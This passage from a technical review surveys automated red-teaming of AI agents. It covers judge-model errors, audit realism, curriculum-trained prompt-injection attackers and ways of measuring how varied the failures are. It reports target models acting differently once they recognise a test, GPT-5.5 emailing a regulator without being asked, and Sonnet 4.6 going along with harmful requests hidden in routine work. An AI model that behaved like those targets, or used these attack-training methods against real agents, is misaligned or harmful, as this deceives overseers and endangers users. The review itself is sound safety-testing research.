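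The mistakes affected some methods more than others. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, it will probably find a harmless reply that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the methods, but the lowest once the rates were multiplied by the judge's precision. Another method uses the judge's score directly to improve its attacks. Across the methods, human ratings of harmfulness changed little as the optimisation went on.

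The title claims that judges do little better than a coin flip, and four other judges did perform close to chance on a balanced sample of these replies. But the sample was unusually hard, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in it. The four judges would do better on ordinary replies. The hard sample is still the relevant one for a search, because a search returns the replies that a judge has flagged.

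Judges of agent runs have weaknesses that a search could exploit. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer runs and a failure to notice when a tool call contains wrong values or names a tool that doesn't exist. A search rewarded by a judge that prefers longer runs might drift towards tests that just make the agent take more steps.

A fixed check on the final state removes most of this risk, because the wording of the agent's reply can't change an account balance. If the search has to use a judge, a different judge or a person should confirm the results. Sorokin and colleagues change the instructions for their final safety verdicts but keep the same model, so some mistakes may pass both stages. A tester can also adapt Mohammadi's comparison with correct originals by pairing each promising test with a harmless version, such as the same folder without the second bill, and discarding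 the test if the judge flags both.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, it would take about 12 flagged replies to be 95% sure that at least one was harmful, assuming the judge's mistakes were independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on every reply, collecting more doesn't help.

### Noise in driving tests

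A measured distance avoids the judge's errors but still varies between runs. In *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Klikovits and Arcaini (2021) simulated a car crossing a junction while another car ignored a stop sign. They moved the second car's starting position in steps and ran each position 30 times. The closest distance between the cars varied by up to several metres for the same starting position, and no position led to a collision in all 30 runs. The driving software passes messages between separate processes, and small differences in timing change what happens.

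Such *flaky* tests are common. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a finding that a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator are potentially flaky. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports rates of up to 74% in some set-ups, and that reruns changed the number of failures randomised testing detected.

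Noise misleads a genetic algorithm because selection favours lucky results. A test that normally produces a three-metre miss may come within 20 centimetres once, and the search then treats it as one of its best. Running every test several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise, but this is slow when each simulation takes one to two minutes, as Klikovits and Arcaini's did. They compared repeated runs with *neighbour averaging*, which needs no extra simulations because it runs each test once and averages its score with those of the most similar tests so far.

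Each method had a budget of 500 simulations. With a population of ten, running each test five times allowed only 10 generations, while neighbour averaging allowed 50. Klikovits and Arcaini then ran each final test 30 times to find its true average score. On this measure, the methods hardly differed from one another or from a search that ignored noise. The notable exception was that averaging a new test's score with those of its 49 nearest neighbours beat running each test five times. The repeated runs gave accurate scores but left too few simulations for exploring.

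That advantage disappeared when the population doubled to 20 and the budget stayed the same, because the search then had fewer generations in which to build up close neighbours. With the larger population and 1,000 simulations, the methods found tests of similar quality, and repeated runs gave the most accurate scores. Neighbour averaging sometimes made the reported scores more accurate but rarely found better tests, which supports a narrower claim than Klikovits and Arcaini's conclusion that it "clearly outperforms" ignoring the noise.

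Neighbour averaging also assumes that similar tests have similar results. This is reasonable for a car's position or speed, but much less so for prompts, where changing one word can turn compliance into refusal. Agent testers could perhaps use it for numerical features, such as the number of files in a folder, but would otherwise have to repeat runs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another check for driving tests, which is to trust a result more when two simulators agree.

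### When repeats are worth their cost

Language-model agents also vary from run to run, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. If a test makes the agent fail in 5% of runs, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, close to the 60 given by the 3/p rule of thumb. Those runs would cost $0.59 to $2.36 at T-MAP's one to four cents each, and would take one to two hours in Klikovits and Arcaini's simulator.

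New random tests are always at least as good as repeats for finding a first failure, whatever the mixture of failure rates, so a tester looking for one need not run every test 59 times. Suppose one test in 50 fails 5% of the time and the rest never fail. Running one random test 59 times has a 1.9% chance of finding a failure, because that test probably never fails. Running 59 different random tests once each has a 5.7% chance.

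Repeating a test becomes worthwhile when its result is about to affect a decision. If 20 tests each have a 5% failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails in a given generation, and the search will rank it above the others although it is no better. Rerunning only the apparent winners a few times takes far fewer runs than repeating the whole generation. A few repeats can distinguish a test that fails half the time from one that fails 5% of the time, but are too few to detect smaller differences. A tester needs about 430 runs of each test for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.

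Repeated runs also show how often a discovered failure happens, so a tester may reserve some runs for confirmation. If a fixed check shows that the agent paid the wrong bill, the failure is real even if it never happens again, and more runs only estimate its frequency. If a judge flagged the run, the tester first needs to check the record, because the agent may not have failed. Asking the same judge again is of little use. With its randomness turned off, Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave the same verdict, confidence level and explanation for both runs in each of the 151 pairs with matching replies.

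Simplifying a test can mean fewer runs are needed to reproduce a failure. *Delta debugging* removes parts of a failing test while the failure remains. With flaky systems, each step would normally need many runs, so Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, try reductions provisionally, repeat runs only when necessary, and go back if a reduction has removed the failure. They tested the method on a lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm, and found that the reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. If removing irrelevant files from the agent's folder raised the failure rate from 5% to 30%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take nine runs instead of 59.

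## Testers that adapt during a run or learn from many runs

T-MAP and STELLAR write each test before the target agent starts work. A tester that responds during the run can also find failures that depend on timing, as GARL did when it moved a dog under a descending drone. GARL's agent first needed 12 hours of reinforcement learning, but a general language model can already hold a conversation, so it can play a user and react to the target without further training.

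### An auditor that makes up the world as it goes

Petri's auditor works from a *seed instruction*, a short description of the kind of situation to create. It plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*).

A fixed test of the agent that might pay the wrong bill has to put November's bill in a folder before the run starts, and the run is wasted if the agent looks somewhere else. An auditor can wait until the agent lists a folder and then include November's bill in the listing. If the agent asks which bill the user means, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try two file names that are harder to tell apart. Rollback is a local search around a near miss, like AV-FUZZER's, but within a single audit.

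An invented world also has drawbacks. There is no real bank balance for a fixed check to inspect, so a judge model usually has to reach the verdict by reading the transcript. The auditor makes up new details each time, so two audits from the same seed are different tests, and repeating an audit is a poor way to measure how often one particular situation causes a failure. Petri's auditor also starts each audit from its seed instruction and carries nothing over from earlier audits, whereas T-MAP can draw on its earlier prompts when it writes a new one.

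This makes very rare failures hard to find. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each of its 181 seed instructions with two auditor models, which gave 362 audits per target. Even if all 362 tested for the same failure, they would have a 95% chance of finding it only if it happened in at least 0.8% of audits. In practice the seeds cover many kinds of behaviour, so each kind gets only a few audits.

### When the target recognises the test

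Capable models often notice that an audit is a test, and may behave better because of it. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the target sees them. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave appear later in the conversation, surrounded by ordinary content, and some targets overlooked them.

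Many models don't say when they suspect a test, so researchers also use the *realism win rate*. They show a copy of the target one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, ask which is more realistic, and count how often it picks the audit. A rate of 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the average rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the amount of cheating did not change significantly.

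In the third and latest major version of Petri, Anthropic separated the auditor from the target so users can change either one. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it would run in during real use, such as the coding tool Claude Code. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this software supplies the system prompt and tools, which the auditor would otherwise have to invent.

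Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the effects of Dish and a second technique, *critique refinement*, in which the auditor drafts four possible actions before each turn and revises each twice using criticism from a copy of the target. The copy then picks the most realistic version. The table gives the realism win rates.

| Target | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding tasks | With Dish, coding tasks |
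|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

On coding tasks, combining the two techniques worked better than using either alone for every target. But these rates are all far below 50%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 identify the audit more than nine times out of ten.

For about the cost of critique refinement, an ordinary audit can run for 235 turns instead of 30. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this, allowing rollback and judging every branch of the conversation separately. On all three targets, the worst behaviour they found this way was more concerning than anything critique refinement produced. But the branches were less realistic. On Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic one had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds.

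The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of extra branches. The judge's score both selected the most concerning branch and measured how concerning it was, so part of that branch's lead is probably luck. The team avoided this problem for realism by selecting the branch with one set of real transcripts and measuring it with another. Their advice still seems right for current models. They recommend using the testing budget for more branches to find as many failures as possible, and for realism if the target may be behaving well because it has recognised the test.

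Realism also changed which failures appeared. Standard audits often led GPT-5.5 to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. These audits combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and no human to turn to. That combination never occurred in the realistic audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic audits. It went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work, but refused in standard audits of the same seeds, where the harm was explicit.

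### How a group of attempts teaches a tester

Petri's auditor is as skilled in its first audit as in its last. Training changes the tester itself, so that it becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Several recent red-teaming models learn by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The tester receives a task and writes K different attempts at it. For prompt injection, the task names the user's request, the action the agent should be diverted into, and the place where the text will appear.
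2. The target runs once with each attempt. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent performs the action and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward r with the group's average r̄ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation σ. The result, (r − r̄)/σ, is called the *advantage*.
4. The algorithm changes the tester's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

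Suppose K is 16 and one attempt succeeds. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 3.87 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.26. The update strongly favours the successful attempt. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the tester learns nothing from those runs.

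The chance that a group teaches anything follows directly. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − s)ᴷ and all succeed with probability sᴷ. A group is useful in every other case:

chance of a useful group = 1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) averages this formula over all the training tasks to explain why training fails against the most robust models. For groups of 16, it gives the following figures.

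| Success rate per attempt (s) | Chance that a group is useful | Average runs per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | about 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 29 |

When s is small, the tester needs about 1/s runs per useful group, whatever the group size. Doubling the group size to 32 would make each group about twice as likely to be useful, but each would also take twice as many runs. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a trained tester therefore needs about 1,000 runs to get its first useful group, and a genetic algorithm with a yes-or-no score needs about as many to find a first failure to use as a parent. After that, the genetic algorithm probably does better, because it can start varying the failure at once, while one useful group changes a large model only slightly.

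### What helps when successes are rare but not absent

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, identify two further problems with training on rare successes. The first is that the tester copies the few attempts that happened to work, so its attempts become more alike and it stops exploring before it has found anything better. PISmith counters this with a bonus for varied output, which is largest when the average reward is low. The bonus switches off when the output is varied enough, because otherwise the tester would drift into writing nonsense.

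The second problem is that the few successes have little effect on the update because failures far outnumber them. PISmith multiplies the advantage of a successful attempt, by up to five in the example setting, and reduces the multiplier as successes become more common.

An earlier method, RL-Hammer, trains against an undefended and a defended target at once, so that the easier target provides some reward. In one test of prompt injection against GPT-5-nano, PISmith succeeded on 95% of single attempts, RL-Hammer on 86% and ordinary GRPO on 11%.

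Neither of PISmith's remedies solves a true cold start, when the advantage is zero. Multiplying the advantage by five then has no effect, and a bonus for variety makes the tester try different things but gives it no information about which are better.

### Training against a sequence of targets

In Climbing the Hill, Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter language model to attack two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and the more robust Terra. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection tests covering shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. They trained the tester only on the GitHub tests, then evaluated it on all 560, with ten attempts at each.

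Training directly against either model failed completely with both PISmith and RL-Hammer. The team then trained the tester against a sequence of increasingly robust targets, a form of *curriculum learning*. Each stage used the same training tasks and algorithm (PISmith) and changed only the target.

| Training sequence | Evaluated on | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
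| Luna directly | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra directly | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison. Both testers had two stages of training and started on an easier model, yet one reached 1.4% and the other 87.5%. Neither extra training nor simply moving from a weak model to a strong one can explain that difference. The tester that started on GPT-4o-mini learned to beat it with a blunt approach that almost always fails against more robust models. Training on GPT-5-nano favored a subtler approach that still worked occasionally on the next target.

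GARL's agent trained in a surrogate, and what it learned carried over to the full simulator. Training a tester on an easier language model is not guaranteed to help it test a harder one, so its developers have to measure whether it does.

Yin and colleagues propose a test for this that takes little compute. Before each stage, they freeze the tester and try it against the next target. If it never succeeds, they choose a different target. Before the Terra stage, they made ten attempts at each of the 180 GitHub tests. The tester that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The one that had also trained on Luna succeeded on 1.9% of attempts, and at least once in ten attempts on 6.1% of the tests. The same training on the same data then brought it to 45.0%.

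The average success rate can also be misleading. If all 180 tests had the same 1.9% success rate, ten attempts at each would have succeeded at least once on about 17% of them, not 6.1%. The roughly 34 successes came from only about 11 tests, and a group of ten attempts at any of the others would have given the tester nothing to learn from. Uneven difficulty always lowers the share of useful groups below what the formula gives for the average rate, so a tester can be closer to a cold start than its average success rate suggests.

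Zero successes in 1,800 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.17%. At that rate, about one in 38 groups of 16 attempts would still contain a success and so be useful for training. The tester that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra ended with a success rate of 1.2% per attempt on the GitHub tests, so it must have had something to learn from. A very weak learning signal fits that result better than Yin and colleagues' account, in which this stage never had a signal to start from. Longer training might have got further, but it would have taken many more attempts.

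### Using a trained tester on other models

Building a sequence for every new target would take a lot of resources, so it matters whether a trained tester works on models it was not trained against. Yin and colleagues took the tester they had trained against Terra and tried it on six new models without further training.

| New target | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
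| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The same small model without red-team training never succeeded on five of the six, and its success rate within ten attempts on the sixth, Muse-Spark-1.2, was 0.2%. SecOPD, in the second row, is a training method meant to make a model resist this kind of adaptive attack.

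The tester was less consistent across tasks. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten attempts on 80% of the tests in the GitHub domain, which it had trained on, but on only 15% of the shopping tests. It also succeeded on 29.9% of the tests against Terra in a different benchmark, AgentDojo.

A tester that partly succeeds against a new target is also a good starting point for more training. After another stage of training against Muse-Spark-1.2, the tester's success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained tester then reached 73.9% against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which it had not trained on. Without the extra stage, the tester reached 22.0%.

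Sol, the most robust version of GPT-5.6, was too expensive for the team to train against. Without training on it, their tester succeeded on 2.9% of attempts overall and 7.9% on the GitHub tests. The 7.9% is higher than the 1.9% that was enough to start the Terra stage, and both figures cover the training tests, so a training stage against Sol would have a fairly good chance of working.

Some failures are rare only for particular testers. Prompt injection against Luna looked nearly impossible for an untrained model, but succeeded in two thirds of attempts after two well-chosen stages. An estimate of p from random or untrained attempts can therefore be a very poor guide to what a trained tester will find.

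### Letting a search find the first successes

A curriculum gets past the cold start by making the target easier. Another way is to train a small model to imitate successes that a more capable tester has already found. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents with tools, and is the nearest counterpart in agent testing to the vehicle methods in which search and learning feed each other. Its search produces training examples for the learner, whereas RIGAA uses the learner to produce starting tests for the search.

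The first stage produces a varied set of tests. For each agent and type of risk, such as leaking private data, GPT-5 lists specific bad outcomes and then writes several tests for each outcome. It is given the tests it has already written for that outcome, and each new test must differ in either the tools the agent would use or the source of the harm, which can be the user or something the agent reads.

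In the second stage, if the agent behaves safely, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reads the record of what the agent did and rewrites the test to make it succeed, up to three times. This is closer to iterative refinement than to a genetic algorithm, because there is no population or crossover. The record improves the rewrites. Among tests that a GPT-5-mini agent at first refused, three independent rewrites succeeded on 34.2%. Showing R1 its own earlier versions raised this to 37.8%, and adding the record of what the agent had done raised it to 45.6%.

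Zhou and colleagues then collected 1,950 successful rewrites and trained Qwen3-8B, a model about 80 times smaller than R1, to reproduce them and a short, structured account of the reasoning. They trained it further with GRPO in groups of six. The table shows how often each model turned a refused test into a successful one within three rewrites, averaged over five targets.

| Model that rewrites the tests | Success rate |
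|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to reason in a set structure | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the successful rewrites | 48.1% |
| The same, then trained by reinforcement learning | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to reason in a set structure | 50.7% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating what the search had found. Imitation added 17.5 percentage points over the untrained model using the same structure, and reinforcement learning added another 3.1. The search and reinforcement learning probably used similar numbers of runs. The search started from 9,600 tests and needed at most 38,400 runs, while reinforcement learning needed about 28,200 (4,700 prompts with six attempts each). But Zhou and colleagues did not train a model by reinforcement learning alone, so their results don't show how many runs the search saved.

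Reinforcement learning did not face a cold start, because attempts already succeeded often enough to learn from when it began. A success rate of 48% within three attempts corresponds to about 20% per attempt if the attempts are independent. At that rate, 74% of groups of six attempts are useful. The targets were also fairly easy, since about half of the original tests worked on GPT-5-mini without any rewriting. The study therefore supports searching before learning, but not for failures that the search hardly ever finds.

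According to the abstract, the small model beats the much larger R1. When R1 uses the same structured reasoning, the small model leads by half a point, which is well within the noise for a test set of 384. A tie is still useful, because the small model wrote only about a third as much text as R1. It did worse than R1 on agents whose tools were all missing from its training data, although training still improved it by 18.7 points there.

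The same kind of language-model judge rewarded the tester in training and decided whether its attacks succeeded in the evaluation, so a tester that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score better in both. Zhou and colleagues added a reward for staying faithful to the original test, which limits how far the tester can drift, but another language model judged part of that faithfulness.

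### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI trains GPT-Red through *self-play* with a varied set of defender models that learn at the same time, rather than against a fixed sequence of targets. GPT-Red earns reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earn reward for resisting it and finishing their original task. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red may control, such as part of a file, an email or a banner on a web page.

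Self-play can work as an automatic curriculum. If the defenders start out weak and improve along with the tester, the success rate stays away from 0% and 100%, so groups of attempts remain useful. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Red had to overcome a cold start, and it has not published the model's size, its training algorithm or the number of runs. It says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest runs of *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product.

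In one trial, GPT-Red and human red-teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The page doesn't give the number of attempts by either, so a difference in attempts may explain part of the gap. Another trial used ten scenarios in which a coding agent might leak data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did with red-teaming instructions, and used fewer tokens. This trial is small, but it tests more directly what GPT-Red's special training adds.

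By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the resulting Sol model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If GPT-Red trained against Sol on those attacks, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of 16 would be useful at that rate, so GPT-Red would be close to a cold start.

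The 0.05% is Sol's failure rate against a tester whose attacks it had seen in training. Against the four-billion-parameter tester from Climbing the Hill, which had never trained on Sol, Sol failed on 2.9% of attempts. The two rates come from different kinds of test, since AgentDyn hides its text in material the agent reads, so their ratio means little. But the smaller tester's result is a good reason not to treat 0.05% as Sol's failure rate under prompt injection in general.

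## Measuring how different the failures are

A tester that finds one way to make an agent fail can repeat it hundreds of times, and every repeat adds to the failure count. The repeats help developers reproduce the bug and estimate how often it happens, but they don't reveal other bugs. Many studies therefore report how diverse the failures are as well as how many they found.

A "diverse" set of failures can have different inputs, behaviour or causes, and a difference in one doesn't always mean a difference in the others. Suppose an agent gets ten differently worded requests to pay a bill, and each time it pays November's bill again because it picks the file by its name. The inputs are diverse, but the behaviour and the cause are the same. If the agent made the same wrong payment in another run because it had read only the start of a long file list, that would be a new cause of the same behaviour.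 Developers mostly care about causes, but inputs and behaviour are much easier to measure.

### Distance and coverage in vehicle tests

Liang and colleagues measured the diversity of GARL's drone-landing tests by their *parameter distance*, the average distance between all pairs of tests:

ρ = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tests, xᵢ is the list of numbers that encodes test i, and d is the straight-line distance. The paper describes this as the diversity of the violations, but the formula covers every test, including those in which the drone landed safely (about four in five for GARL).

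Parameter distance also depends on the scale of each parameter. In GARL, positions range from −1 to 1 and weather settings from 0 to 0.15, so moving an object across the whole map counts 13 times as much as going from clear air to the thickest fog allowed. The table shows the effect on two invented pairs of failing tests. In the first pair, both failures happen when a dog walks under the drone and crashes its planner, but at opposite ends of the map. In the second, the marker is in the same place in both tests, but one failure is the planner crash and the other happens because fog hides the marker.

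| Pair | Marker positions | Fog settings | Causes | Distance | Distance with both ranges rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same crash twice | −0.8 and 0.8 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Crash and hidden marker | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.01 and 0.14 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

On the original scales, the pair with one cause scores 12 times as high as the pair with two. Rescaling reverses the order. On either scale, moving the markers in the first pair further apart would raise the distance without adding a cause. (GARL's formula would halve all four values, because it also averages in each test's zero distance to itself.)

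An average distance can hide near-copies too. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, evolved roads that make a car leave its lane, and used each road's median distance from the others as a second fitness score. The team treats two roads as duplicates if they are less than 0.2 apart. The median distance of the final 1,174 roads averaged 0.6, but the average road was only 0.15 from the nearest road in the data used to train the team's failure predictor. Only about 300 were more than 0.2 away, so by the team's threshold roughly three quarters of the new roads were near-copies of roads they already had.

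Liang and colleagues also used *trajectory coverage*, which measures behaviour. They divided the map into cubes with two-metre sides and counted those that the drone passed through in runs with a violation:

coverage = cubes visited in failing runs / all cubes

Parameter distance and coverage can rank testers differently. On the Court map, genetic search alone and the trained agent with random scenes each found about 57 violations in 400 runs. Genetic search had the higher parameter distance (0.16 against 0.13), but its failing flights covered 4.92% of the space, against 8.43% for the trained agent's. It also missed two types of failure that the trained agent found. On Lawn, the two testers had equal coverage.

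Coverage rises with the number of failures, which gives GARL an advantage. On Court, its 82 violations covered 11.24% of the space, and random testing's 37 covered 3.51%. Coverage also doesn't identify causes, because the same planner crash covers far more space when it occurs in ten places than in one.

### Measures for agents

Text has no coordinates, so red-teamers usually compare prompts by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine distance between two embeddings a and b is

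d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) averages this distance over all pairs of attacks that aim at the same behaviour, then compares the averages for a trained attacker and its untrained version. This can detect an attacker that keeps succeeding while its attacks become more alike. It makes sense to compare only attacks that aim at the same behaviour, because otherwise an attacker that used a single trick on 25 topics would look diverse.

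*PersonaTeaming* (2025) uses a simpler measure, word overlap, which scores prompts as more diverse when they share fewer words. But shared words are a poor guide to what causes a failure. "Pay my December bill" and "settle last month's invoice" have no words in common and could lead to the same mistake. "Turn off the fan" and "kill the fan" do share words, but probably only the second would make BMW's assistant refuse. *PersonaTeaming* also has a more useful measure, which subtracts the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful one. The result represents the change that made the attack work, which is closer to the cause of the failure.

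As a measure of behaviour, T-MAP's count of distinct tool-call sequences is the closest counterpart to a drone's trajectory. But an agent may make the same calls whether it pays the right bill or the wrong one: list the folder, open a file, send a payment. Only the file name and the amount differ, so a useful count has to include the values the agent passes to each tool.

Testers can also sort failures into categories and measure how evenly they are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for agents, does this separately for the consequence (such as an unauthorised transfer), the method, and the place where the injected text appeared. It uses two scores, which in their standard forms are

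normalised entropy = −(Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln C

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of failures in category i and C is the number of categories. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories. Suppose one tester's 12 failures fall 10, 1 and 1 into three categories, and another's fall 4, 4 and 4. Both testers cover every category, but the first has an entropy of 0.52 and an index of 0.29, while the second has 1 and 0.67.

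None of these scores measures how successful a tester is. In a comparison of attack methods, *OpenRT* (2026) reports that one method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity of only 0.174, while a much more diverse method succeeded 11% of the time.

### Rewarding diversity during the search

Left to itself, STELLAR concentrates on the parts of its feature space where it has found the most failures. Sorokin and colleagues therefore built STELLAR-D, which keeps an archive of failures and gives each new test an extra score, its distance from the nearest archived failure:

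D(x) = min d(t, x), over all t in the archive

Here d is the embedding distance between two requests. The search tries to raise this score while lowering the answer-quality scores. Because the formula uses the nearest archived failure, a test that nearly duplicates one failure can't score well, however far it is from the rest. A failure enters the archive only if it is more than 0.2 from everything already there.

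STELLAR-D also replaces some of the worst-scoring tests in the population with new random ones, a step called *repopulation*. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

To compare testers, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the testers and clustered them by the embeddings of the request and the reply. A tester's coverage is the share of these clusters that contain at least one of its failures. Coverage doesn't account for types of failure that all the testers missed.

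A tester with more failures will reach more clusters even if its failures are no more varied. With ten equally common clusters, 10 random failures reach 65% of the clusters on average, and 50 reach 99%. To remove this effect, the team randomly drew the same number of failures from each tester, equal to the smallest number any tester had found in that comparison. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results. In the table, "diversified search" is STELLAR-DS, and the last column compares total failures before sampling.

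| System | Coverage, plain search | Coverage, diversified search | Coverage, random testing | Failures, diversified search relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 50% | 58% | 65% | 1.6 times |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 86% | 82% | 1.8 times |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 99% | 94% | 1.2 times |
| Car control, open-source | 47% | 50% | 54% | 2.0 times |
| Car control, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 1.0 times |
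| Average | 72% | 78% | 78% | 1.5 times |

STELLAR-D, with its random replacements, averaged 77%. On the first four systems, diversified search found 56% to 75% as many failures as plain search, but usually more than random testing did.

Random testing does well on coverage because it samples the whole feature space evenly, so its failures are spread out too. All the testers came close to 100% coverage on the two BMW systems. On the other three systems, coverage averaged 57% for plain search, 65% for diversified search and 67% for random testing. Plain search was furthest behind on GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models that failed least often on safety questions. It reached 25% of the clusters there, compared with 42% for diversified search and 54% for random testing.

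However, comparing equal-sized samples doesn't measure how many types of failure a tester will find in two hours. On GPT-OSS-120B, plain search found 155 failures and random testing found 21, so the comparison used only about 20 of the 155. All 155 might well cover more clusters than random testing's 21, and developers would have the full set to examine.

Plain search is the best choice for finding a first failure or many examples of a known weakness. For finding different bugs to fix, I expect diversified search to be the safer default, because its failures are about as varied as random testing's and it usually finds them sooner. Random testing is reasonable when the target fails often or when guided search has no advantage, as with BMW's car control. It also doesn't use a fitness score, so a judge's mistakes can't steer it toward false alarms.

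Clustering failures still doesn't identify their causes. For BMW's car-control system with GPT-5, an expert looked at 20 tests per cluster, and the team then merged related clusters into six failure types. The most common type, ignoring part of a request, could have several causes, such as too many devices in one sentence or a garbled word. Two other types are changing something the user didn't mention and confirming a change that never happened. Sorokin and colleagues illustrate both with the same reply, apparently to the same request, which they shorten in one example, so a single run can evidently count towards two types.

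### Do the cells of a grid match real causes?

Testers who use quality-diversity search often report the share of grid cells it has filled. This share is informative only if the axes they chose in advance separate different weaknesses.

A filled cell doesn't always contain a failure. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* counted a cell as filled whatever the test's outcome. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no test in any cell succeeded. On the other three models, the best-scoring tests included the same setting of one axis, so tests in several cells may have exploited the same weakness.

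Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, traced filled cells back to a cause. They tested models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Their search edited correct solutions to make the answer wrong and looked for edits that still raised the overall score. The grid sorted these edits into five types and five sizes. On one Qwen model, the search found 44 such edits in 10 of the 25 cells, which might suggest ten different weaknesses.

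A controlled comparison pointed to one main weakness. Shihab and Afrin tried five simpler types of edit, all of which made the final answer wrong in the same way. All 47 successes came from the two types that also added padding. Padding works because the overall score is the average of the step scores. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and an edit adds m steps with an average of ū, the overall score changes by

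m(ū − r̄) / (k + m)

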